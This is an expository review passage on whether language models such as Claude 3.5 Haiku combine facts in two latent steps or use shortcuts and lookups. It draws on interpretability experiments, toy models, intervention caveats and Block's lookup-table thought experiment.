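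Karmim and colleagues found a similar limit in ordinary English. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, an employer and other attributes, and a friend and an enemy. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on short biographies and asked them questions, including two-hop questions such as when a person's friend was born. With ordinary training, the models reached about 97% accuracy on single facts but only about 1% on two-hop questions. Models with 124 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

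The researchers then added sentences that combine two facts, but only about some of the people. In the best version, accuracy on two-hop questions about these people rose to 76%, although fine-tuning had not included those questions. Accuracy for the other people stayed at 1–2% in every version. This result doesn't prove that the model learned a two-step method, because the added sentences could have taught it direct associations between people and answers. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations specific to each person.

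Accuracy stayed at 2% when the added sentences named the friend, but rose to 54% when they left the friend unnamed. A model may therefore learn less about combining facts silently from reading that Dallas is in Texas, whose capital is Austin, than from reading about "the capital of Dallas's state".

Real training data is much less controlled. Related facts often appear together in long documents, and Karmim and colleagues say it is unclear whether appearing together can replace sentences that combine the facts. These shared appearances could help explain why large models succeed much more often than these small ones.

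### Looped models and ordinary training

*DiscoLoop* (2026) proposes a looped architecture that converts the model's prediction after the first loop back into a token embedding and adds it to the second loop's input. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested this design in a different setting and found that it answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions whose bridge entities had never served as bridges in training. An 8-layer transformer and a plain looped model did no better.

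Zhang and Chen built looped models, called Baton, that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as if it were a word in the text. The two best variants answered nearly all the questions correctly when trained only to predict the final answer. When they were trained to predict every token, as real language models are, one never got above 1%. The other reached an average peak of 78% and then declined, although it could still recall both facts.

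Training on every token can interfere with the first hop because the bridge entity is never the next word. In "Anna's mother's birthplace is", the bridge entity is Anna's mother. The model should identify her when it reaches "mother", but at that point it is trained to predict the words that follow. In the variant that failed, removing only this kind of target raised peak accuracy from zero to 81–98%.

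In the Dallas prompt, too, "Dallas" is followed by "is", so the next-token objective doesn't directly reward a model for representing Texas at that position. Any reward has to come from better predictions of later words such as "Austin".

### A shortcut that works on unseen questions

If a model correctly combines facts it never saw together, that seems like good evidence that it works in two steps, since it can't have memorised an answer it never saw. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) describe an exception in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*.

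Lin and colleagues trained models on single facts of the form *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, then tested whether the models could go from *a* to *c*. Without further training data, the models failed. The researchers suggest that nothing forces a model to treat *b* as the same thing when it is an output and when it is an input. So they added examples in which the model repeats *b*, which they call the identity bridge. The models could then answer two-hop questions they had never seen.

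To find out how, the researchers analysed a very simple model that adds up one row of scores for each input token:

$$f(X) = \left(\sum_{t} E_{x_t}\right) W$$

$E_{x_t}$ is the embedding of token $x_t$ and *W* converts the sum into logits. This model has only one step, so it can't find Texas first and then use it. An example with invented numbers shows how it can still get the right answer:

| Input | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
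|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| "state containing" | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| "capital of" | −4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dallas + "state containing" | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The relations only determine whether the answer is a state or a capital. Everything else comes from the row for "Dallas", which favours both Texas and Austin. The 2 for Austin links Dallas directly to its state's capital, and the model learned this link without ever seeing Dallas and Austin together.

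The link arises because training favours compact solutions in which tokens share structure. The identity bridge teaches the model that the input "Texas" should favour the output "Texas", and the single fact that Austin is the capital of Texas teaches it that "Texas" should also favour "Austin". The input "Dallas" favours "Texas" too, so the most compact solution gives "Dallas" some of the same preference for "Austin". Without the identity bridge, the Dallas row would have equal entries for Austin and Sacramento, and the model could not choose between them.

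GPT-2 models trained on the same data had a similar pattern of scores. They also got worse at the same rate as the simple model when each source entity had more possible bridges. Lin and colleagues conclude that standard transformers tend to solve these tasks by shortcut. The models performed better on the harder tasks with stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, or with smaller starting weights. Their vectors for *a* and its first relation also became more like their vectors for *b*, as one would expect if the models were starting to use *b* as an intermediate step.

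The evidence from pretrained models is less clear. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several models on single facts from TwoHopFact and gave them prompts with the first relation missing, such as the name of a novel followed by "was born in the city of". On questions the models had learned to answer, the probability of the author's birthplace increased. They interpret this as a direct link from the novel to the city. But a model could also infer that the prompt is about the novel's author, identify the author, and then recall the birthplace.

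A shortcut from Dallas to Austin does not have to be a memorised sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku could link the two names directly even if they had never occurred together in its training data, because both are connected to Texas. Testing the model on unfamiliar cities would therefore not show whether it combines two facts, unless the test also included interventions on the bridge entity, which here is the state that connects the two cities.

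### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model completes one hop after the other, the bridge entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* tested this with Patchscopes, a tool that inserts a vector from one layer and token position into an unrelated prompt that asks the model to describe something. If the model then describes Texas, the researchers count Texas as readable at that layer and position.

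They looked for the bridge entities at the last token of the source entity ("Dallas" in the running example) and for the answer at the last token of the question. On questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly, they found the following:

| Hops | First bridge entity readable from layer | Answer readable from layer | Answer readable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 | 37% of questions |
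| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 | 46% of questions |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 | 70% of questions |

The layer numbers are averages, and the last column covers only questions where both entities became readable. On average, two-hop questions follow the expected order, and the bridge entity appears more than five layers before the answer. But in over a third of cases, the answer appears first. The researchers call this layer-order inversion, and it becomes more common with more hops.

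Some of these early answers may be noise. A vector from a shallow layer contains little context, so the model may output a common country or city that happens to be correct. When the researchers removed the outputs least related to the question, the average gap on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8. The increase with the number of hops is harder to explain by noise alone.

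The researchers propose that a model recalls several related facts at once, some of which may be later in the chain, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the answer. They describe the result as a mixture of routes. For a two-hop question, this can be written as:

$$P(e_3) \approx P(\text{hops})\,P(e_2\mid e_1,r_1)\,P(e_3\mid e_2,r_2) + P(\text{direct})\,P(e_3\mid\text{direct}) + \cdots$$

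Suppose the two-hop route has a weight of 0.7 and each hop succeeds 90% of the time, while the direct route has a weight of 0.3 and succeeds half the time. The total is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or about 0.72, most of which comes from the two-hop route. The researchers don't estimate these weights for real questions.

To test whether early activity affects the answer, they replaced individual activations with ones from a run in which they had added noise to the source entity. In GPT-J, changing early activity at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the correct answer more than changing activity at the source entity. In the stronger Llama3-8B, changing this early activity had a much smaller effect than changing activity at the source entity. An early trace of the answer may therefore act as a hint that matters more in weaker models.

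This weakens the claim that Texas comes first and Austin second, if the claim means that every trace of Texas appears before any trace of Austin. A direct link could make "Austin" readable early, and the Texas features could then add enough support to make it the final answer. For the same reason, seeing Texas in an earlier layer than Austin would not prove that Texas led to Austin. The swap experiments avoid this problem because they don't rely on which becomes readable first.

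### Several possible bridges at once

The usual description also assumes that the first hop has a single result. Shalev and colleagues question this using a prompt about the first letter of the colour of a common banana. In the middle layers of Llama-2-13B, "yellow" was active, along with other colours such as brown and green. The letters y, b and g later became active in the same order. The researchers call this distributional reasoning, because the second hop seems to work on a set of candidates at once.

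They studied 6,547 prompts about celebrities, all with the person's country of birth as the bridge entity. There were 14 types of question, including the country's capital and its telephone calling code. With the logit lens, they read the scores of 117 countries at each layer and used them to predict the scores of the possible answers in the last layer:

$$\vec{A}_2 = Q_2\,\vec{A}_1$$

The vector $\vec{A}_1$ lists the scores for the countries, and $\vec{A}_2$ lists the scores for the answers. The matrix $Q_2$ depends only on the type of question, so it is the same for every celebrity. On the Dallas prompt, $\vec{A}_1$ might contain 5 for Texas, 2 for Oklahoma and 1 for Louisiana. If $Q_2$ multiplied each state's score by 0.8 and assigned the result to that state's capital, Austin would score 4, Oklahoma City 1.6 and Baton Rouge 0.8.

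From about two-thirds of the way through the models, the country scores explained more than half of the variation in the answer scores, on average across models and question types. For calling codes in Llama-2-13B, they explained 86%. Country scores from the middle layers also predicted the final answer scores better than the answers' own scores from those layers did.

Shalev and colleagues then asked the models about invented people, for whom no correct answer exists. A matrix fitted to real celebrities still explained over 30% of the variation. A stored answer for each person could not explain this result. The models therefore seem to connect countries with answers in a similar way even when the country is only a guess.

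The researchers acknowledge that they did not test causation. The country scores might only reflect which country the model has identified, while the model computes the answer from other activity that carries the same information.

If the account is correct, "Texas, then Austin" is the strongest of several parallel chains, and weaker ones lead through other states to other capitals. The *ADAG* experiment on Llama is compatible with this, since "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta" became more likely without the neurons for Dallas and Texas. These could be answers from weaker chains, or just the capitals the model tends to produce when it lacks information about the place. A direct test would strengthen Oklahoma slightly in the middle layers, keep Texas strongest, and check whether support for "Oklahoma City" rises in proportion.

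## Computing the answer or looking it up

If a model can run weaker chains through Oklahoma or Georgia alongside one through Texas, "computing" the answer can't mean following a single path. Lindsey and colleagues contrast two-step reasoning with a shortcut, but a third possibility resembles both and affects how much the swap experiments prove.

### Three hypotheses about "Austin"

According to the stored-association hypothesis, the model uses the whole question to look up the answer. The answer is *h*(Dallas, state, capital) = Austin, where *h* is a list of questions and their answers, and nothing in *h* stands for Texas.

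According to the independent-cues hypothesis, "Dallas" supports words connected with Texas, whatever the question asks for, and "capital" supports the names of capitals, whatever the place. "Austin" belongs to both sets. The score of a candidate answer *a* is a sum:

$$S(a) = p(a\mid\text{Dallas}) + c(a\mid\text{capital})$$

According to the chain hypothesis, the model first finds the state and then uses it to find the capital:

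$$b = f_1(\text{Dallas},\text{state}), \qquad \text{answer} = f_2(b,\text{capital})$$

The second function receives *b*, not "Dallas", so replacing *b* with another state should give that state's capital.

The idea of independent cues comes from research on single facts. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied how an open model, Pythia-2.8B, completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They split each attention head's output by the words it came from and measured which answers each part promoted. Some heads read mainly from the subject and promote words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read mainly from the relation and promote many countries, almost regardless of the subject, so "Italy" gets support from both kinds of head.

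Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive if several components each raise the logit of the correct answer, they differ in which other answers they raise, and their sum favours the correct answer, even if some components alone would favour another. In their toy example, a model has to recognise multiples of 6. It could memorise them all, or it could add 1 for an even number, add 1 for a multiple of 3, and subtract 1.5. The second method gives 0.5 for 12, −0.5 for 8 and −1.5 for 7, so only multiples of 6 score above zero.

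The same method could answer the Dallas question, as these invented scores illustrate:

| Cue | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| "capital" | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Probability | 84% | 11% | 4% |

"Dallas" alone would favour Houston, and "capital" alone would not distinguish between the two capitals. The softmax turns a lead of two points into a large majority of the probability. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this favours additive solutions, since some support for wrong answers does little harm and several simple mechanisms need fewer steps than a long chain.

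### What each hypothesis predicts

| Experiment | Stored association | Independent cues | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Austin" loses support, with no particular replacement | another capital | another capital |
| Replace Texas with California | still "Austin" | "Sacramento", if the California features favour that word | "Sacramento" |
| Ask a different question about Texas | correct only if the model stored that answer too | correct if the answer is linked to Texas and typical of the question | correct if the model knows the fact about Texas and can use it |
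| Ask about a city never seen beside its state capital | wrong | correct if the city activates words connected with its state | correct if the model knows both facts and can combine them |

Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals in the first experiment and "Sacramento" in the second. Both results are evidence against the model relying only on a stored association, but they don't show whether it combines independent cues or follows a chain of steps. Success on unfamiliar combinations of facts doesn't fully settle this either, because Lin and colleagues' one-step model also succeeded on them by adding up scores.

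The hypotheses can also be combined. "Dallas" might activate a representation of Texas, which then supports words connected with Texas:

$$b = f_1(\text{Dallas},\text{state}), \qquad S(a) = p(a\mid b) + c(a\mid\text{capital})$$

Here the model finds the state in a separate step, but the second step is a sum of cues. This version fits the Haiku graph well, since the Texas and "say a capital" features both have direct edges to the output. But both also feed the "say Austin" features, whose thresholds can make them respond only when both are active.

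### The argument for a Texas step

The case that Haiku computes its answer through Texas can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. On the Dallas prompt, the model represents Texas.
2. "Dallas" causes this representation.
3. Changing the representation changes the answer.
4. The new answer is the capital of the new place.
5. Therefore, the model computes "Austin" through Texas.

Premise 1 depends on what "represents" means. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and plays a causal role in robust behaviour related to it. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing works. Someone using the map to find their way relies only on the information about the streets, so in that use it represents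 the streets and not the ink.

By this standard, finding active Texas features isn't enough for premise 1, and the experiments behind premise 3 have to show that the features play a causal role. The paper also argues that a representation should help explain behaviour across a range of tasks. The Haiku experiments used the Texas features for only one question. The swaps from "France" to "China" in later Claude models provide some evidence of reuse, but not of the Texas features.

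Probes can neither confirm nor refute premise 1. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, trained small transformers on questions about invented people. Judging by how they generalised, some models memorised the two-hop answers and others seemed to combine facts. Linear probes could not clearly tell the two kinds apart. The bridge entity was no easier to read in models that seemed to combine facts than in those that memorised, and hardly easier than an arbitrary other relation of the first person. A probe's failure to find Texas would therefore be weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

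The best evidence for premise 2 is the comparison with the Oakland prompt, where California features replace the Texas ones. But "Dallas" might activate Texas features even if the question did not require the state. Chughtai and colleagues found that some heads still extract "basketball" from Michael Jordan's name when the prompt is about his country. If Haiku retrieves Texas in the same automatic way, the chain could still work, because a later step can use a result the model would have retrieved anyway. The only mistake would be to say that the model looks up the state because the question requires it.

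The evidence for premises 3 and 4 comes mainly from the swaps. Even if both premises are true of the swaps, the conclusion follows only if the model reaches its answer during the swaps the same way it normally does.

### Routes that an intervention might create

Lindsey and colleagues sometimes had to set activations well outside the normal range. In another experiment, they tried to make Haiku give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym. The answer changed only once the synonym features reached about four times their activation on a prompt that asked for a synonym, and the researchers used six times that level.

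Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that this research multiplied some feature values by as much as 15. They ask whether such interventions put a network into states it would never reach on its own, and whether results from those states explain its normal behaviour.

Even a combination of normal values can be unnatural. Suppose all of a network's normal states lie within 1 unit of the centre of a plane. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. If researchers combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), they get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 units from the centre. Grant and colleagues also found that all three common intervention methods they looked at in practice moved the model's activity away from its natural distribution.

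This does no harm if later layers are unaffected by the direction in which the activity has moved, but it can mislead researchers if the unusual activity switches on a part of the network that is normally silent. Suppose a neuron promotes "Sacramento" but needs an input of more than 10 from the California features to become active, and on ordinary text this input never exceeds 6. If researchers triple an input of 6 to 18, the neuron becomes active and the model answers "Sacramento". The experiment appears to confirm the expected circuit, but the answer came through a neuron that plays no part in the model's normal behaviour.

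A random side effect of this kind is unlikely to explain the results of the swaps in Haiku, because swapping in each of five places produced the correct capital. But a route that is normally inactive could contain correct associations, such as one between California and Sacramento. The five results would then show that the model has stored these associations, but not that it uses them on the Dallas prompt.

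Interventions at normal strengths would be better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts in later Claude models by exchanging two values already present in the vector, and the new answer still came first in more than half of cases. These swaps are less extreme, but the plane example shows that exchanging normal values doesn't guarantee a normal state.

Grant and colleagues suggest adding a term to the training of an intervention that keeps the altered activity close to natural activity. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without making the intervention less accurate. They consider it a first step. The method applies to interventions learned by training, so researchers would have to adapt it before using it on hand-picked groups such as "Texas".

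### Texas as a cue for other words

The California features might just make words connected with California more likely, including "Sacramento". The "capital" features would then be enough to select "Sacramento" over "Hollywood" and "Los Angeles". If so, premise 4 is true, but the model never looks up the capital of California.

This objection applies mostly to the second step. If inserting California changes the answer, the answer still depends on which state the model represents. The combined version above, with a Texas step followed by a sum of cues, would give the same result. The objection is stronger if the "Texas" group is just a collection of Texas-related words, with no feature for the state itself.

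Some questions could distinguish adding cues from using the state as an input. The postal abbreviations of Alabama and Louisiana are AL and LA, so the same two letters are the answers to these four questions:

| City | First letter of its state's abbreviation | Last letter of its state's abbreviation |
|---|---|---|
| Montgomery, Alabama | A | L |
| New Orleans, Louisiana | L | A |

Let *x* and *y* be how strongly the cues from Alabama and Louisiana favour "A" over "L". Let *u* and *v* be how strongly the words "first" and "last" do. If the model simply adds the cues, it has to meet four conditions to answer every question correctly:

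$$x+u>0, \qquad x+v<0, \qquad y+u<0, \qquad y+v>0$$

Adding the first and last conditions gives *x* + *y* + *u* + *v* > 0. Adding the middle two gives *x* + *y* + *u* + *v* < 0. They can't both be true, so no sum of independent cues can give the right answer to all four questions. A chain can, because the second function can treat each combination of state and question separately.

State capitals don't create this conflict, since no city is the capital of two US states. A model can therefore answer the Dallas question by adding cues together, and more swaps between states and their capitals would not rule this out. Questions about a country's capital, language and continent have a similar weakness, because all the answers are words linked to the country.

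Real models may also fall between the two hypotheses. Chughtai and colleagues found mixed heads that read from both the subject and the relation. What these heads read from the relation often favours the correct answer too, because information about the subject has already reached the relation's words, so the two cues are not fully independent. Most of their evidence comes from one fairly small model and a small set of handwritten prompts about single facts. It shows that adding up cues is a realistic alternative, but not that Haiku does this.

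### How much the shortcut contributes

Even if the Texas step is natural, it might affect the answer less than the direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" does. Researchers could measure the Texas step's share of the effect by tracking *Y*, the logit for "Austin" minus the logit for "Sacramento".

Suppose *Y* is 8 on the Dallas prompt and −8 on the Oakland prompt, a difference of 16. Researchers then run the Dallas prompt and replace only the Texas features with California ones, at the strength these have on the Oakland prompt:

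| *Y* after the swap | Change due to the state | Remaining difference | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 12 | 4 | through the state |
| 5 | 3 | 13 | outside the replaced features |

If the effects are additive, the remaining difference comes from everything that doesn't pass through the replaced features, including the shortcut. A swap strong enough to make "Sacramento" the top answer could look the same in both cases.

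The calculation may be inaccurate because thresholds can make the combined effect of two routes differ from the sum of their separate effects. The Texas share would also come out too low if the features captured only part of the model's representation of Texas.

The shortcut objection therefore counts against the claim that Haiku gets to "Austin" only through its representation of Texas, but Lindsey and colleagues don't make that claim. If the interventions are realistic enough, premises 3 and 4 support the view that this representation contributes to the answer, but they don't show how much.

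### Each step is also a lookup

Even if the model does follow this chain, one could argue that it isn't computing anything, since each of the two steps is a lookup. Chughtai and colleagues describe facts in language models as one-directional lookup tables, and suggest that this helps explain why a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A".

Both steps may well be retrieval from memory, but a chain of two lookups differs from a single lookup in how much the model has to store and which new questions it can answer. Suppose there are *n* cities in *m* states, and people can ask *k* different questions about each state. A table of complete answers needs an entry for every combination of city and question, or *nk* entries. A chain needs *n* entries to find the state and *mk* entries to answer questions about states. For 1,000 cities in 50 states, this gives:

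| Questions per state | Complete answers: *nk* | Chain: *n* + *mk* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 2,000 |

The table of complete answers takes slightly less storage than the chain if people only ask about the capital, but ten times as much if they ask 20 different questions about the state. If the model then learns that one more town is in Texas, the chain can answer all 20 questions about that town's state, while the table needs 20 new entries.

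A transformer may need more storage than this, because the second lookup has to come after the first. If it kept one copy of the facts about states for direct questions and another in later layers for two-hop questions, the chain would need *n* + 2*mk* entries. With 20 questions, that would be 3,000 entries, still far fewer than 20,000.

Johnston and colleagues tested a similar argument by measuring how much information models stored. Each invented person had 17 relations to other people, such as a mother or a boss, and four other properties, such as an employer. For 1,000 people, this makes 21,000 single facts and 357,000 possible two-hop answers. Earlier research had found that transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter. Comparing models of different sizes with this limit let the researchers estimate whether the models had stored each fact once, stored it twice or memorised the two-hop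 answers separately.

The results without a chain of thought best fitted the assumption that models store each fact twice. When the models used a chain of thought, they came closer to storing each fact once. The estimate is rough, since the researchers measured only about 1.6 bits per parameter for single facts and the curves for two-hop questions did not follow the limit closely.

The models could answer two-hop questions that they had never seen, but only if each fact had appeared in the same position, first or second, in other two-hop questions. This also suggests that the models stored facts separately for each position, because a single store that worked in either position would not have had this restriction.

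A model doesn't always learn the solution that requires less memorisation. In one experiment, Johnston and colleagues gave each person only four relations and four properties, and trained the models on ten two-hop questions for every direct one. The models memorised two-hop answers, barely learned the single facts and could not answer any of the held-out questions. The researchers think that memorising two-hop answers reduced errors faster at first but used up the models' limited capacity, so the models could not later learn the single facts without getting worse at the answers they had memorised.

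The storage argument therefore applies to many questions taken together, and is little evidence about one pair as familiar as Dallas and Austin. A model could use a chain for most cities and also store a direct link for Dallas, which would take one extra entry.

The description "just two lookups" also leaves out the connection between them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports an attempt to make a model chain invented facts by training the first facts into earlier layers and the second facts into later ones. The model still failed to connect them unless it wrote out the intermediate step.

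### A machine that only looks things up

The philosopher Ned Block describes an extreme version of the table of complete answers in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It contains every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. When a person types a sentence, a machine using the table picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on.

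This machine would give a sensible reply to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Even if the reply is right about intelligence in general, the word "Austin" alone doesn't reveal which process produced it.

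Block also considers the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Block replies that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible. He describes a smaller version that stores conversations as a tree, so that a beginning shared by several conversations is stored only once. But the branches after "Dallas" and "Houston" would still be separate, so each would need its own copy of "Austin".

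Even with billions or trillions of parameters, no language model could contain a table of this size. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) nevertheless uses Block's machine as a null hypothesis, the explanation to accept until evidence rules it out. It concludes that rejecting this hypothesis still depends on studying how models learn and what happens inside them.

Tests on new inputs provide part of that evidence. *Representation in large language models* compares a lookup table to a printed multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and can't give the answer to 13 × 12. It also discusses Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on move sequences from Othello games. Researchers removed a quarter of the game tree from its training data, then tested it on games that included the missing part. Its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the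 version trained on the full tree. A lookup table of its training games could not have done this.

According to the paper, such tests make pure lookup very implausible in these cases but aren't conclusive evidence of representation. Neither result shows how the model answers the Dallas prompt, because a model that computes most of its answers can still have memorised this one. Interventions provide more specific evidence, because Block's machine has no internal state representing Texas that researchers could replace with California on both the Dallas and Houston branches.

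### Lookup as a step in addition

The addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that retrieval and computation can be parts of the same process. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path works out the last digit and another estimates that the sum is near 92. The last-digit path includes what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup table feature, which responds to adding a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9. This feature activates features for sums ending in 5, which combine with the estimate to give 95.

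The model, like many people, has memorised that adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. But this fact alone doesn't answer the question, because 15, 25 and 95 all end in 5.

A simple threshold unit could not recognise a sum without such an intermediate step. Suppose the unit adds up the inputs from the two numbers and becomes active above some threshold. To recognise sums of 5, it must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for these two problems add up to the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of problems have 1 and 2 in the first position and 3 and 4 in the second. The unit must therefore also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, although neither sum is 5. Separate features for particular pairs of numbers avoid this problem, and later features can combine their results. The abbreviations AL and LA create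 the same kind of conflict.

The model also uses this lookup in texts that don't look like addition problems. For example, it must predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 is active too. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with a feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the last digit comes from 9 + 9 = 18.

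Suppressing the feature had a weak direct effect on the predicted year, but it also weakened the features for the sum, and this was enough to change the answer. In this example, the retrieved fact affects the output mainly through a later step.

The result of a lookup can also become the input to another calculation. Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27". In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model's output towards "9", but features that respond to a longer expression also help direct the 9 into the multiplication. Lindsey and colleagues think this graph suggests a general strategy in which the model uses the same lookups in different circuits. The evidence for the Dallas prompt is similar. The model may have retrieved Texas from memory, but Texas also seems to be an input to the choice of "Austin".

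### Multi-step computation and reasoning

In multi-step computation, a process produces an intermediate result that a later step depends on. A calculator does this when it works out (4 + 5) × 3, and Haiku does it on the Dallas prompt to the extent that its answer depends on the intermediate result "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues call this "reasoning", though the word often implies more than this.

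One stronger meaning is being able to apply a rule to any suitable facts. Someone who understands "the capital of the state containing" can use it with any city as soon as they learn its state. The models of Johnston and colleagues could not do this, even when they combined facts successfully, because they could not use a fact in a two-hop position where it had never appeared in training. So a model can compute an answer in two steps without having a general rule for combining facts. The Haiku experiments don't test for such a rule, since all the swaps use familiar places and the same question.

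Block says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. This richness may involve abstract principles of problem solving and learning, but he doesn't define it further. A two-step circuit could meet the definition of multi-step computation and still fall far short of the richness Block has in mind.

Reasoning can also include choosing which steps to take. The Dallas question states both relations, so the model has little to choose. The journal reference doesn't mention addition, so the model has to recognise that addition is useful and select the right numbers before the feature for 6 and 9 can help. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it does this.
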